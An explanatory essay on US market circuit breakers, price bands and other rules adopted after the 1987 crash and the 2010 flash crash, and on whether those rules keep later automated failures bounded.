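# Rules written after automated market failures, and whether they keep the next failure bounded

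## What a bounded failure is and how a failure becomes a rule

Computer programs carry out much of the trading in US shares and futures, and their failures can do damage within minutes. Regulators and exchanges have answered the largest failures with new rules. They introduced trading halts after the crash of October 1987, limits on the price moves of single stocks after the crash of 6 May 2010, and controls on brokers and exchange systems in the years around 2012, when a software fault caused ruinous losses at the broker Knight Capital. None of these episodes brought down the wider financial system. The claim under test is that automated failures have stayed bounded because each one led to rules that stopped it from recurring or growing. The claim also matters for the future because AI systems that choose and place trades without a person approving each one began trading for retail customers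 in 2026, under rules that mostly predate them.

A bounded failure is one whose damage stops well short of disabling the wider system, even if the people directly hit lose heavily. The crash of 2010 was bounded in this sense. About two billion shares changed hands in its worst twenty minutes, and more than 98% of them traded within 10% of their price at the start, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press summary of the official findings. Some of the rest sold for a penny. A failure mode is a particular way a system can go wrong, and much of the argument depends on whether the next failure will share its mode with an earlier one.

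### How a trade works

An exchange matches buyers with sellers. For each stock, it keeps an order book, a running list of the prices at which traders are willing to buy or sell and how many shares they would trade at each price. Most investors cannot send orders to an exchange themselves, so they go through a broker, a firm with the right to trade there.

Five days after the crash, Schapiro (2010), then chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), explained the two basic kinds of order to Congress in *Testimony Concerning the Severe Market Disruption on May 6, 2010*. A limit order states the worst price the trader will accept, and may never trade if the market moves away from that price. A market order states no price and trades at the best price available, then the next best, until the whole order has traded.

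How bad a price a market order can get depends on liquidity, the volume of shares that other traders are ready to buy or sell near the current price. Suppose the book for a stock holds bids for 100 shares at $40.00 and 100 at $39.90, and the only lower bid is at one cent. A market order to sell 300 shares gets $40.00 a share for the first hundred, $39.90 for the second and one cent for the last. In 2010, dealers who had to quote prices at all times posted one-cent bids like this as placeholders, known as stub quotes, and never expected anyone to trade against them.

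Liquidity can also vanish, because the professional trading firms that supply much of it can cancel their orders instantly. The Joint CFTC-SEC Advisory Committee warned in *Recommendations Regarding Regulation of Trading in Equity Securities* (2011) that order books can empty quickly and prices can crash even without extraordinary news.

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a set price on a later date. The most important one here is the E-mini, which tracks the S&P 500 index of large US companies and trades on the Chicago exchange CME. Traders who think the whole market is too expensive often sell this future first, because that is simpler than selling hundreds of stocks. Other traders watch for gaps between the future and the shares, and sell the shares when the future drops, so a fall in Chicago reaches share prices in New York almost at once.

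Share trading is scattered across many venues. The New York Stock Exchange handled 79.1% of the trading in its listed stocks in 2005 and 25.1% in 2009, by Schapiro's figures. To give everyone one view of prices, all exchanges must send their quotes and trades to a central processor, which merges and publishes them. FINRA's *National Market System Plans* describes the agreements that govern this consolidated data feed. The exchanges have until April 2027 to replace those agreements with a single one, according to IEX's *Equity Consolidated Data Plans ("SIP" Plans)*. The feed matters in a crisis because traders who distrust their data stop trading. The advisory committee found that delays in the feed in 2010 did not change trade prices but were one reason many electronic traders withdrew.

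### Who writes the rules

Two federal agencies regulate these markets. The SEC oversees shares and the exchanges and brokers that deal in them, while the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) oversees futures. A crash that spreads from E-mini futures to the stock market therefore moves from the CFTC's jurisdiction into the SEC's.

Neither agency writes most of the detailed rules. US law makes each stock exchange a self-regulatory organisation, which sets and enforces rules for its own members. FINRA, the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, does the same for brokers. The SEC calls self-regulation under its oversight a basic premise of the law, and exchanges must file proposed rule changes with the agency for review. The SEC opens those filings to public comment through *Self-Regulatory Organization Rulemaking*. Futures exchanges can change their rules with fewer formalities. For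 security futures, a hybrid product that both agencies regulate, the SEC's *Proposed Rule Changes of Self-Regulatory Organizations* (2008) lists three ways for a change to take effect: a written certification filed with the CFTC, a CFTC decision that no review is necessary, or CFTC approval.

An exchange's rule binds only that exchange, which is a problem when a stock trades on a dozen venues. In 2010, the New York Stock Exchange had its own mechanism for slowing trading in a falling stock. Some observers told the SEC that it had made matters worse by sending orders to other markets, though others thought it had drawn in buyers. Joint industry plans address this problem. Under SEC Rule 608, two or more self-regulatory organisations can write common rules and file them with the SEC, which must approve them if it finds them necessary or appropriate in the public interest or for the protection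 of investors. Limit up-limit down (LULD), the system that keeps trades in each stock inside a moving price band, is one such plan.

The exchanges write these plans. When they asked to make LULD permanent, the fund industry's trade association objected that investors' representatives had no place on the committee that runs it. The SEC can also take over what a plan covers. Traders Magazine's *SEC Issues Proposal to Restructure the Consolidated Audit Trail* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency proposed taking direct control of the database of orders and trades that regulators use to reconstruct events, which the exchanges and FINRA have until now run through a joint plan.

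### From incident to permanent rule

In the textbook sequence, an incident leads to a staff investigation, a proposal, public comment, sometimes a pilot, and finally a permanent rule. The path from the 2010 crash to Limit Up-Limit Down (LULD) included all of these steps, but it also shows how far practice departs from the textbook order.

On the day of the crash, the SEC and the CFTC promised to publish findings and recommendations (SEC, 2010). The investigators faced more than 17 million trades in a single hour, across markets where an order on one exchange could trigger programs on others within milliseconds. Their staffs still issued *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (CFTC and SEC, 2010) twelve days after the crash. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* dates the full findings 30 September.

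The first new rule took effect more than three months before the staffs finished explaining the crash. Four days after the crash, Schapiro met the heads of six markets and of FINRA, and they agreed on the outline of stronger trading halts. In June the exchanges used their own rule filings to begin a stopgap pilot that paused trading in individual stocks after sharp price moves.

A formal proposal is more deliberate. The SEC tells investors that it sometimes begins with a concept release, which sets out a problem and asks questions. The proposal follows, with the text of the rule, its purpose and an analysis of its economic effects. In January 2010, four months before the crash, the SEC published a concept release on the structure of the stock market. It drew over a hundred letters, but the SEC Historical Society's *Reevaluating the National Market System* records much less discussion than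 officials had hoped for, and credits the crash and the report on it with giving the SEC its agenda. The SEC had therefore raised some of the questions already, and the crash made them urgent. The CFTC came to the subject in a similar way. Its *Concept Release on Risk Controls and System Safeguards for Automated Trading Environments* cites a run of high-profile failures as its background.

Since February 2025, an executive order (Federal Register, 2025) has required independent agencies to send significant proposed and final rules to the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs before publishing them. The order covers both the SEC and the CFTC, according to the law firm Katten's note *President Trump Executive Order on Supervision of Independent Agencies*.

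Public comment typically lasts 30 to 60 days, according to an older SEC guide. Anyone may write in, but in practice only a small group of experts comments on a rule about price bands. The proposal to make LULD permanent drew three letters, all in favour, one of them with signatories from BlackRock, Vanguard, Citadel Securities and more than a dozen other firms.

A pilot puts a rule into force for a limited time so that regulators can see how it works. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Approving the Eighteenth Amendment* (2019) gives the dates for LULD. The exchanges filed the plan in April 2011 to replace the stopgap pauses. The SEC approved it as a pilot in May 2012, explaining that the exchanges and the public needed practical experience before a final decision. The pilot began in April 2013, and the exchanges amended the plan fourteen times and extended the pilot six times. The plan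 became permanent in April 2019, almost nine years after the crash that prompted it.

Even a permanent rule stays open to revision. The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Notice of Filing of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) describes proposed temporary price bands, generally 20% above and below recent prices, for the overnight sessions that some exchanges intend to open. The exchanges proposed this limit before the new kind of trading had begun, so it does not fit the simple pattern of a rule following a failure.

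The process tends to produce repairs rather than redesigns. The SEC came under strong pressure to abolish high-speed trading after the crash, and again after a best-selling book attacked it in 2014. Instead, the agency added halts, broker controls and standards for exchange technology one after another, an approach that gives the SEC Historical Society's *Fine Tuning* its title.

### Two kinds of repair

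Those additions differ in what their writers need to know about the failure. A cause-specific fix, such as the ban on stub quotes, removes or blocks one known cause. Investigators saw that shares had sold for a penny because penny bids were in the order book, and the new rules made dealers keep their quotes closer to the market. The fix works well against that cause but has no effect on any other.

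A cause-independent limit caps the damage from a failure, whatever caused it. Under the stopgap rule of June 2010, if the price of a covered stock moved 10% or more within five minutes, trading in it stopped on all markets for at least five minutes. Nobody had to know whether a typing error, a faulty program or real news had moved the price. Such a limit appeals to a regulator in a hurry because it can be adopted before the cause is known. Schapiro was already considering these pauses when she told Congress that the root cause of the vanished liquidity was unclear.

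A limit that ignores causes also stops trading that ought to continue. The advisory committee noted that a single erroneous trade had several times set off a five-minute pause in a stock with nothing else wrong with it. Such a limit can also fail to trigger in a plunge, because its designers still have to guess what to measure and where to set the threshold. At its lowest point on 6 May 2010, at 2:47 p.m., the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large companies, was 9.16% below the previous day's close. The market-wide halt then in force required a fall of 10% up to 2:30 p.m. but 20% after that, so even a slightly deeper plunge would not have triggered it.

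### Three explanations for the bounds

Suppose it is true that the failures stayed bounded. At least three explanations fit.

The rules may have made the market robust, meaning able to absorb failures of unforeseen kinds. When the exchanges asked to make LULD permanent, they cited a study by SEC economists that found less extreme short-lived volatility under LULD than under the earlier pauses, and their own assessment, which found fewer cancelled trades. This is fairly weak evidence of robustness, because the study's result depended on the method used and the study compared LULD with another limit rather than with no limit. Stronger evidence would be a failure with a new cause that happened after the rules were in place and stopped where the limits were meant to stop it, or stocks under a limit faring better than similar stocks without one on the same bad day.

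Or the rules may protect only against kinds of failure already seen. The advisory committee seemed to fear this in 2011, when it urged regulators to write rules "on an ex ante basis rather than an ex post basis", that is, before failures rather than after them. Nautilus' *Why the Flash Crash Really Matters* argues that the crash was no fluke and that markets behave like earthquakes and avalanches, in which a small disturbance can set off an extreme effect. If so, removing the last trigger achieves little, because countless others could have the same effect. That is a strong argument against fixes for specific causes, but a much weaker one against limits that apply whatever the trigger. Evidence for this explanation would be that each new failure had a cause the rules didn't cover, or that the safeguards themselves caused trouble under conditions their designers hadn't considered. There is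 a hint of the latter in LULD's history, as the exchanges had to amend it after the turbulent morning of 24 August 2015 to avoid repeated pauses in the same stocks.

The last possibility is that human traders, cancelled trades or luck did more to keep the failures bounded than the rules written after each one. The 2010 crash is the best evidence for this, because it ended before any of the rules it inspired existed. The Dow regained 543 points in about a minute and a half. That evening the exchanges agreed to cancel trades at prices 60% or more away from their level before the plunge, which undid transactions in 286 securities. Schapiro told Congress that people can assess and respond to highly unusual events in a way that pre-coded programs cannot. The staff report, as quoted in Benzinga's *SEC Report Lessons Learned From the Flash Crash*, found that many firms ran trading pauses of their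 own.

But cancelling trades takes away the purchases of people who bought during a crash, and the staff report found that uncertainty over which trades would stand can make firms less willing to offer liquidity. The recovery also involved an automatic rule. CME's systems had stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and the advisory committee credited that pause with giving buyers time to return. The pause was a cause-independent limit, but the exchange had installed it before the crash. So the episode counts against the idea that rules written after a failure contained it, while giving some support to automatic limits in general.

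This last explanation would be more likely if crashes stayed just as small in markets without comparable rules, or if recoveries began before any safeguard had triggered. Near misses would also support it if their outcome depended on the time of day or on one person's decision. If human judgement kept these failures bounded, protection should weaken as fewer people are involved in the process.

Different explanations can be true of different episodes, and there have been too few large failures to separate the explanations cleanly with statistics. The staggered introduction of the single-stock pauses helps a little, because protected and unprotected shares traded side by side for some months in 2010 and 2011. The pauses covered the S&P 500 first, then about a thousand large companies, then the remaining stocks.

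## Halting the whole market, 1987 to 1998

The oldest of these rules is the market-wide circuit breaker, which stops all US stock trading when a broad index falls by a set amount in a day. No such rule existed on Monday 19 October 1987, when the Dow fell 508 points, or 22.6%. It had fallen 12.8% and 11.7% on the two worst days of the 1929 crash.

### How selling led to more selling

President Reagan gave a task force under Nicholas Brady 60 days to explain the crash. The Presidential Task Force on Market Mechanisms (1988) traced it to the previous Wednesday, when the government announced a larger trade deficit than investors expected and members of Congress moved to end tax benefits for corporate takeovers. Prices fell on the news, and the fall set off mechanical selling.

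Much of that selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy that pension funds and other large investors used to limit their losses. A computer model calculated how much of a fund to hold in shares at each level of the market. That amount shrank as prices fell, so the fund had to sell as the market fell. SEC commissioner Grundfest (1988), in *October 19*, gave the example of a fund that holds $3 million of shares when the Dow is at 2,500 and plans to hold none by 2,200. It sells $1 million at 2,400, another $1 million at 2,300 and the rest at 2,200. One fund can do this with little effect on prices. If many large funds follow similar rules, their sales at 2,400 help push the Dow down to 2,300, where they must sell more.

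Portfolio insurers managed $60 billion to $90 billion of shares in October 1987. Under a typical model, an insurer had to sell more than a fifth of its portfolio after a 10% fall in the market. The market had fallen about that far by Friday's close, which called for at least $12 billion of sales, but the insurers had sold less than $4 billion. Over the weekend, one adviser told a client to sell 70% of its remaining shares on Monday. Other traders could see that the insurers had more to sell, and some sold first, hoping to buy back at lower prices.

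The insurers preferred to sell index futures in Chicago. Index arbitrageurs, who profit from gaps between futures and share prices, spread the selling to New York. On Monday they bought cheap futures and sold $1.7 billion of shares through DOT, the New York Stock Exchange's electronic order system. One insurer also sold about $1.1 billion of shares directly, in 13 batches.

DOT received orders for 396 million shares that day, and the mechanical printers on the trading floor fell behind. Some orders went through at prices far from those when customers placed them. From about 2 p.m. many arbitrageurs stopped using the system because they no longly knew what price they would get. Their withdrawal reduced selling in New York but also removed buyers of futures in Chicago. Futures dropped far below the price of the shares, which scared off potential share buyers, and the Dow lost almost 300 points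 in the last 75 minutes of trading.

Off-exchange trading depended on dealers who quoted prices by computer and telephone. In the 50 leading Nasdaq stocks, their automatic systems for small orders were unavailable for an average of 43% of Monday. Some dealers stopped answering their telephones, and others had more calls than they could take. The task force heard many reports of small investors who could not reach their brokers, but it had no way to count them.

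Prices fell furthest on Monday, but the financial system came closest to breaking down on Tuesday. Traders heard rumours that a clearinghouse might fail. Clearinghouses guarantee trades and collect money from the losing side each day to pay the winners. The rumours were false, but CME's clearinghouse was hours late paying about $1.5 billion to two investment banks, and lenders became wary. By midday many large stocks had stopped trading. The main Chicago options exchange suspended trading at 11:45 a.m. and CME at 12:15 p.m., without a common plan.

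No clearinghouse defaulted, and the Dow ended Tuesday 102 points higher. The Federal Reserve had promised before the opening to supply the financial system with cash, and companies announced more than $6 billion in share buybacks. As in 2010, the recovery came before any of the rules the crash inspired. The task force believed that without the Federal Reserve, far worse consequences had been a real possibility.

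Tuesday also offers some evidence for halts. In the 45 minutes after CME suspended futures trading, the Dow rose 125 points. When futures reopened, it lost almost 100 points in half an hour. The task force attributed this to the suspension shutting out insurers who could sell only futures and removing the alarming gap between futures and share prices. That is plausible, but companies were also announcing buybacks that day, which may explain part of the rise.

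### The Brady report and its critics

The task force concluded that shares, futures and options formed a single market under separate sets of rules. It also described an "illusion of liquidity": each portfolio insurer assumed that it could sell quickly near the current price, as a single seller could on a normal day, but they could not all do so at once.

The Brady report on the 1987 crash made five recommendations. One agency, probably the Federal Reserve, should handle the issues that cut across markets. The markets should share a clearing system, and margins, the deposits that traders must put up, should be consistent between shares and futures. Regulators should be able to see who is trading what across all the markets. The markets should also have coordinated circuit breakers.

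The task force argued that circuit breakers would give firms time to settle up and check that their trading partners were solvent, and give buyers time to notice that shares had become cheap. It also hoped that the prospect of a halt would discourage strategies that relied on selling huge amounts at short notice. Finally, it argued that halts would happen anyway. In October 1987, markets without planned halts had been left to "the unavoidable circuit breakers of chaos and system failure".

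The other recommendations made less headway. Alan Greenspan, chairman of the Federal Reserve, declined to have it serve as lead agency. In May 1988 a working group of the heads of the Treasury, the Federal Reserve, the SEC and the CFTC agreed on a trading halt but preferred to keep the existing division of responsibilities. According to *10 Years After*, a review by the SEC officials Lindsey and Pecora, the group also failed to agree on whether to raise margins.

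A committee of inquiry appointed by CME, which included the economists Merton Miller, Burton Malkiel and Myron Scholes, disputed the diagnosis. It found that index arbitrage had not played a major role and that the futures market had absorbed selling pressure. It accepted that portfolio insurance had contributed, but expected the problem to correct itself now that users knew they could not all get out at once. The SEC's staff took nearly the opposite view and found that trading strategies based on futures had significantly accelerated the decline.

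Roberta Karmel, a former SEC commissioner who sat on the New York Stock Exchange's board, compared these reports in an article that Grundfest reprinted. She thought all of them were biased, though a biased report can still be right. Chicago's exchange had an obvious interest in clearing futures of blame, while New York's had an interest in blaming them.

Free-market economists had a stronger objection. Richard Roll of UCLA compared 23 national stock markets and found that the American one had the fifth-smallest fall. The declines began in Asia, and Roll found no link between computer-directed trading and how far a market fell. His findings make it hard to blame American trading programs for the whole crash, but they are weaker evidence against the claim that jammed systems deepened the fall in New York. Grundfest shared Roll's scepticism but guessed that better information and more capacity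 could have prevented 200 to 250 points of the 508-point fall, an estimate he called highly subjective.

Grundfest also suspected that limits on how many index options one investor could hold had done harm by depriving the market of useful information. An investor who wants protection against a crash can buy a put option, a contract that gives the right to sell at a fixed price. The purchase shows other traders that someone wants protection. Portfolio insurance gives much less warning, because the demand for protection appears only when the selling starts.

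Karmel objected that circuit breakers would make market failure official, and doubted that anyone had the legal power to stop institutions from trading elsewhere during a halt. Karmel also predicted that investors would all try to sell as the Dow approached the limit, and that institutions would be more likely than individuals to succeed. Grundfest mentioned Hong Kong, which had closed its market for the whole week of the crash and suffered serious consequences. That was much longer than anyone was proposing for New York.

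A trading halt applies whatever caused the fall in prices, so nobody had to settle how much portfolio insurance or the economy was to blame for the 1987 crash. That probably helps explain why halts were adopted when more ambitious reforms were not.

### Rules 80A and 80B

The New York Stock Exchange adopted two rules, and the first, Rule 80A, was closer to a fix for a specific cause. The exchange proposed it in February 1988. It barred index arbitrageurs from sending orders through the DOT system once the Dow had moved 50 points up or down from its previous close, as the Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998) explains. They could still trade by hand, so critics doubted that the rule would do much. A later version let them use the system after such a move, but only for orders that would steady prices. Traders called the rule the collar. From October 1988 the exchange also held back program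 trades, which are large orders for whole baskets of shares, for five minutes if S&P 500 futures fell 12 points.

The Brady report traced the worst hours of the crash to the loss of the arbitrage link between New York and Chicago. Yet the collar, Rule 80A, deliberately weakened that link. It made arbitrage slower and riskier, which tended to widen the gap between futures and share prices.

From October 1988, Rule 80B, the market-wide circuit breaker, stopped trading for one hour if the Dow fell 250 points below the previous day's close, and for two hours if it fell 400. The other stock and options markets stopped too. CME adopted matching halts for falls of 30 and 50 points in S&P 500 futures, and a half-hour pause after a fall of 12 points. The SEC and the CFTC wanted a planned interruption to replace the improvised ones of 1987, and said they were not trying to keep prices from reaching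 new levels.

The working group had chosen 250 and 400 points because they were roughly 12% and 20% of the Dow at the time. It expected quarterly reviews to keep the thresholds near those percentages. Instead, the markets renewed the rule each year with the same point values while the Dow more than tripled. The figures below come from the SEC's *Trading Analysis of October 27 and 28, 1997* (1998), except the last percentage, which is calculated from the Dow's previous close of 7,715.

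| Date | First halt | Second halt |
|---|---|---|
| October 1988 | 250 points (12%) | 400 points (19%) |
| July 1996 | 250 points (4.5%) | 400 points (7%) |
| 27 October 1997 | 350 points (4.5%) | 550 points (7.1%) |

By 1995 the two agencies had noticed that the thresholds, which were fixed in points, were shrinking as a percentage of the Dow. In July 1996 they halved the length of the halts and urged the markets to consider higher thresholds, and the SEC repeated the request that October. The markets then proposed 350 and 550 points. The Dow kept rising, and by October 1997 the 350-point threshold was no larger a percentage of the index than the old first threshold had been when the agencies complained about it. A 12% threshold would by then have been about 925 points.

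The 50-point collar shrank even further relative to the Dow, from about 2.4% of the index in 1988 to 0.65% in October 1997. The Chicago Fed counted about 130 triggers of this emergency rule in the six years from 1990 to 1995 and about 310 in 1997 alone, more than one per trading day.

### Would a halt calm sellers or hurry them?

Economists had meanwhile worked out two conflicting accounts of what a halt does. The first grew out of the Brady report. The task force had observed that investors who buy when shares look cheap do not follow a formula and need time to gather information first. Bruce Greenwald and Jeremy Stein, two economists on its staff, developed the idea most fully in *Transactional Risk, Market Crashes, and the Role of Circuit Breakers* (1991).

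Greenwald and Stein argue that during a crash, prices move so fast, and so many orders are waiting, that a buyer cannot know what price an order will get. They call this transactional risk. It keeps cautious buyers away, and their absence lets prices fall further. A halt gives the exchange time to announce how many more shares people want to sell than buy, and at roughly what price trading might resume. With this information, some buyers return. On this account, a halt is useful when traders can no longer get reliable prices, but much less useful when prices are merely falling.

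The other account, Avanidhar Subrahmanyam's *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994), models Karmel's worry. Traders in the model would normally spread their orders over time to avoid moving the price against themselves. If a halt might prevent them from finishing, it is sensible for each of them to trade sooner, even without panicking. The larger early orders move the price more, which makes it more volatile and more likely to hit the limit. This tendency of an approaching halt to speed up selling is called the magnet effect.

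Both accounts can be right, because one describes what happens during a halt and the other what happens before it. Whether a circuit breaker helps on balance depends on how badly information has broken down and how much traders fear being stuck in their positions.

For nine years, there was little evidence to test either account. On 13 October 1989 the Dow fell 190.58 points, or 6.9%, mostly in the last 90 minutes. This did not reach the 250-point threshold, although it was a much larger percentage fall than the one that triggered the first halt in 1997.

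### 27 October 1997

The first market-wide halt came on Monday 27 October 1997, after turmoil in Asian markets raised fears for American company profits. At 1:59 p.m. the Dow was within seven points of the 350-point loss that would trigger a halt, then recovered about 70 points. It reached the threshold at 2:36 p.m., and trading stopped for 30 minutes. After trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in 24 minutes. At 3:30 p.m. it reached the 550-point threshold, which required a one-hour halt and so closed the market half an hour early. The Dow finished down 554 points, or 7.2%. The next morning it fell a further 188 points before recovering to end the day up 337.

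The SEC staff reconstructed the trading and interviewed traders at twelve brokers and three mutual fund groups. Every firm said the first halt should not have happened. The Dow was down only 4.54% at the time, and it had fallen that far on 11 other days since 1945. Most firms had no backlog to clear or cash shortage to fix, so their traders waited. The staff judged the halt harmless but of little use.

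The second halt did more harm. It kept at least one firm from closing out an options position, which cost it more than $1 million. Traders thought losses could have been severe if many options had expired that day, and none of them saw much purpose in the early close.

The staff also found that shares in the S&P 500 fell faster as the day went on. They lost 0.01% a minute from the opening until 1:03 p.m., 0.03% a minute from then until 2:35 p.m., and 0.10% a minute between the two halts. Trading also became more expensive. The effective spread, a measure of what traders lose on the gap between buying and selling prices, rose from 10.6 cents a share in the morning to 18.1 cents between the halts.

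Evidence for a magnet effect before the first halt is weak. Some buyers held back and a few institutions hurried their sales, but prices had already bounced once near the threshold, and trading volume did not surge as it should have if investors were rushing to sell. The evidence is stronger for the second halt. Nearly all the firms said that the 550-point threshold had pulled the market down. Some selling probably moved to the futures market, where traders could fill orders faster in the time left, and share prices followed futures lower.

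Even so, the staff would not say that the second threshold had caused the faster fall. Prices did not accelerate steadily towards it. The sharpest one-minute drops came at around 3:12, 3:14, 3:24 and 3:25 p.m., and the fall eased slightly just before the limit. The market was already volatile, and the evidence came from a single afternoon. The firms could not tell whether traders feared the halt or the loss of the rest of the trading day. If traders feared losing the rest of the day, a similar threshold earlier in the day might have had little effect.

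Firms that traded shares with quantitative models told the staff that the approaching halts had not changed their selling. The firms had not included circuit breakers in their models and had no time to add them that afternoon. Any magnet effect therefore came mainly from people making their own decisions.

The period between the halts fits Subrahmanyam's model better than Greenwald and Stein's. The first halt gave buyers half an hour to think, and many withdrew afterwards. But this was not a fair test of the case for halts, because Greenwald and Stein were concerned with markets in which traders cannot tell what price they will get, and most traders in 1997 could. The staff similarly said that the decline was too small to show how circuit breakers would work in a severe one.

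Order systems, which had failed badly in 1987, mostly held up on record volume. The staff credited ten years of investment in capacity, which the SEC had encouraged through voluntary reviews of exchange technology. Some smaller electronic trading systems went down, and some customers of online brokers had trouble getting access. But the main exchanges avoided the breakdowns of 1987 both before and after the first halt, so the circuit breaker can't be the reason their systems held up.

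### The thresholds of 1998

The markets changed the rule within six months. From 15 April 1998, the thresholds were falls of 10%, 20% and 30% in the Dow. The New York Stock Exchange converted the percentages into points at the start of each quarter, using the Dow's average close in the previous month, so the thresholds could no longer lag years behind the market.

The length of a halt depended on the time of day:

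- **10% fall:** one hour before 2 p.m., half an hour between 2 and 2:30 p.m., and no halt after that.
- **20% fall:** two hours before 1 p.m., one hour between 1 and 2 p.m., and the rest of the day after that.
- **30% fall:** the rest of the day, whenever it happened.

The Chicago Fed found several gaps in the new arrangements. Futures could fall only 20% in a day while shares could fall 30%, so a trader with losses on options and matching gains on futures might have to find cash for the difference in the middle of a crash. New York measured the fall with the Dow and Chicago used S&P 500 futures, so the halts might not start together. The Chicago Fed suggested halting all the markets when a certain proportion of stocks had stopped trading, a rule the Chicago options exchange had used in 1987. This would respond to actual strain in the market, whereas a percentage fall is only a rough sign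 of it. The collar stayed at 50 points.

The circuit breaker halted trading regardless of why prices fell, so it still worked mechanically in 1997, when the selling had little in common with that of 1987. Index arbitrage made up only 8% of program selling in the 46 minutes before the first halt, compared with about 67% during the fall of October 1989. The rule's weakness was that its trigger threshold was too low. Regulators had known this for at least two years, but the exchanges had to agree on a new threshold, and the rising Dow soon offset the increase they settled on.

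The quarterly update dealt with that weakness. The exemption after 2:30 p.m. stopped a moderate fall late in the day from closing the market early, but it also created a gap in late-afternoon coverage that the plunge of 6 May 2010 exposed. The next market-wide halt came only in March 2020, under lower thresholds of 7%, 13% and 20%.

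## Price limits on single stocks after the crash of 6 May 2010

The market-wide circuit breaker depends on a single index, so it does not halt trading when individual stocks collapse but the index falls too little to trigger it, as happened on 6 May 2010. Regulators and exchanges introduced five sets of rules in response over the next two years. The most elaborate was limit up-limit down (LULD), which blocks trades in a stock at prices too far from its recent average.

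### How the crash unfolded

US share prices had slipped for most of the day as investors worried about Greece's finances, and by 2 p.m. the Dow was down about 1.5%. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned against a further fall. The joint SEC and CFTC staff report, released that September, centred its account on this order but did not name the seller. Daly's *The Telltale Trade* identifies the seller as the asset manager Waddell & Reed.

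The company used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or how fast it had to sell. If traders had exchanged 10,000 contracts in the last minute, it would sell about 900 in the next. This works well enough when high volume means that many people want to buy. But on 6 May, some of the first buyers were high-frequency traders, firms whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second and rarely hold much for long. They soon wanted to get rid of the contracts, and passed many of them back and forth among themselves. This raised the volume although few new buyers had arrived, so the program sold faster.

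Traders who watch for gaps between futures and share prices spread the fall to New York. The Dow was down 3.9% by 2:42 p.m. and lost another 573 points in the next five minutes. Schapiro (2010), in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge*, told a Senate subcommittee that some firms that had been active earlier stopped trading as prices dropped. She added that they may have acted properly under the rules of the time, since many high-frequency firms had no duty to keep quoting and may have stopped because of their risk models.

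At about 2:45 p.m., CME's systems stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. Futures began to rise when trading resumed. In its reply to the staff report, CME Group (2010) argued that the pause led to the rally by giving traders time to enter, change or cancel orders. CME had an interest in crediting the pause, but the timing supports its argument.

Many stocks kept falling after the E-mini futures had started to recover. By CME Group's timings, Procter & Gamble reached its low of $39.37 at 2:47:15 p.m., and the consulting firm Accenture traded at one cent at 2:47:54. The New York Stock Exchange had switched both stocks to a slower, partly manual form of trading, which is meant to give its dealers time to find buyers. Other exchanges kept trading at full speed, and orders went there instead, where there may have been fewer buyers. A pause on one of a dozen stock exchanges mostly moves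 the selling elsewhere, whereas a pause in the E-mini stops all trading in it because it trades on only one exchange.

The penny trades happened because market makers, the dealers who must always offer to both buy and sell a stock, had left only stub quotes in some order books. Gregg Berman of the SEC described one such stock at a meeting of the two agencies' advisory committee (minutes in CFTC and SEC, 2010). Its bids fell almost to zero within five seconds, stayed at the stub price for ten seconds or more while trades went through, then recovered about as fast as they had fallen. Some stocks instead traded at extremely high prices, and a buyer paid $100,000 for a share in the auction house Sotheby's.

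Many of the sellers had earlier placed stop-loss orders, which tell a broker to sell if a stock drops to a certain price, say $36 for a stock now at $40. At that point, the usual kind of stop-loss becomes a market order, which sells at whatever price is available. Investors use these orders to limit their losses, but in a plunge the orders add selling when buyers are scarce. The SEC received many complaints from people whose shares had been sold this way at prices far below the close.

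Schapiro reported that short sales accounted for 70% to 90% of the trades against stub quotes between 2:45 and 2:55 p.m. A short seller sells borrowed shares and profits if the price then falls, but a stock at one cent can hardly fall further. A person would probably not have chosen to short a stock at that price, which fits her view that programs made these trades by following their code and that human involvement would probably have prevented them.

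Exchange-traded funds (ETFs), which hold a basket of investments but trade like a single stock, were affected most. More than a quarter of them briefly lost over half of their 2 p.m. price. They also made up about 70% of the securities that fell by 60% or more. One possible reason is that, just before the steepest fall, two exchanges had stopped sending orders to NYSE Arca, where nearly all ETFs have their main listing. Exchanges may do this when they believe another exchange has technical problems, but Arca denied having any that would justify it.

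Schapiro reported on 11 May that the exchanges had cancelled trades in 286 securities, and on 20 May she raised the count to 326. The cut-off for cancelling a trade, 60% away from the last price at or before 2:40 p.m., was arbitrary and had large effects. Someone who sold a $40 stock for $15 got the shares back, while someone who sold it for $17 lost $23 a share.

### Disagreement about the cause

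The staff report emphasized one large seller, which surprised people who had expected it to blame high-frequency traders. But Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, read the report as evidence that there was "no one culprit". Chilton (2010) pointed out in *Crash Cart* that traders were already nervous and buyers already scarce when the fund began to sell. On this reading, the order mattered because of its timing, and another large order might have had the same effect.

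Other accounts put more weight on market infrastructure. The finance scholar James Angel told the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee that bad market data had made the crash worse. The SEC and CFTC staffs had reached a narrower finding, that delayed data led some firms to withdraw. Angel also doubted that regulators could prevent data problems by requiring more capacity, because too many of the companies involved were outside their control and none would willingly pay for systems sized for a once-a-decade event. He preferred safeguards for extreme days.

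In 2015, the US government charged Navinder Sarao, a trader working from London, with manipulating the E-mini by spoofing, which means placing orders with no intention of trading, to make others believe that many people want to sell. The authorities said that this had contributed to the crash, and Sarao pleaded guilty the following year. Records of completed trades show little about spoofing, because the spoofer's orders never trade. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016) therefore examined the entire order book, millisecond by millisecond, in *The Flash Crash*. Grundfest had written about the 1987 crash as an SEC commissioner. Almost six years after the 2010 crash, they presented theirs as the first analysis of this kind.

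The cause of the crash is disputed, but a price limit works the same way whichever explanation is right. Other remedies depend on the cause. If the fund's program was to blame, the obvious remedy is a limit on such programs. If spoofing was to blame, the remedy is enforcement, and if bad data was to blame, it is better data systems.

### Why the market-wide circuit breaker did nothing

The Dow fell 9.16%, short of the 10% threshold. The steep part of the fall began after 2:30 p.m., when that threshold no longer applied anyway.

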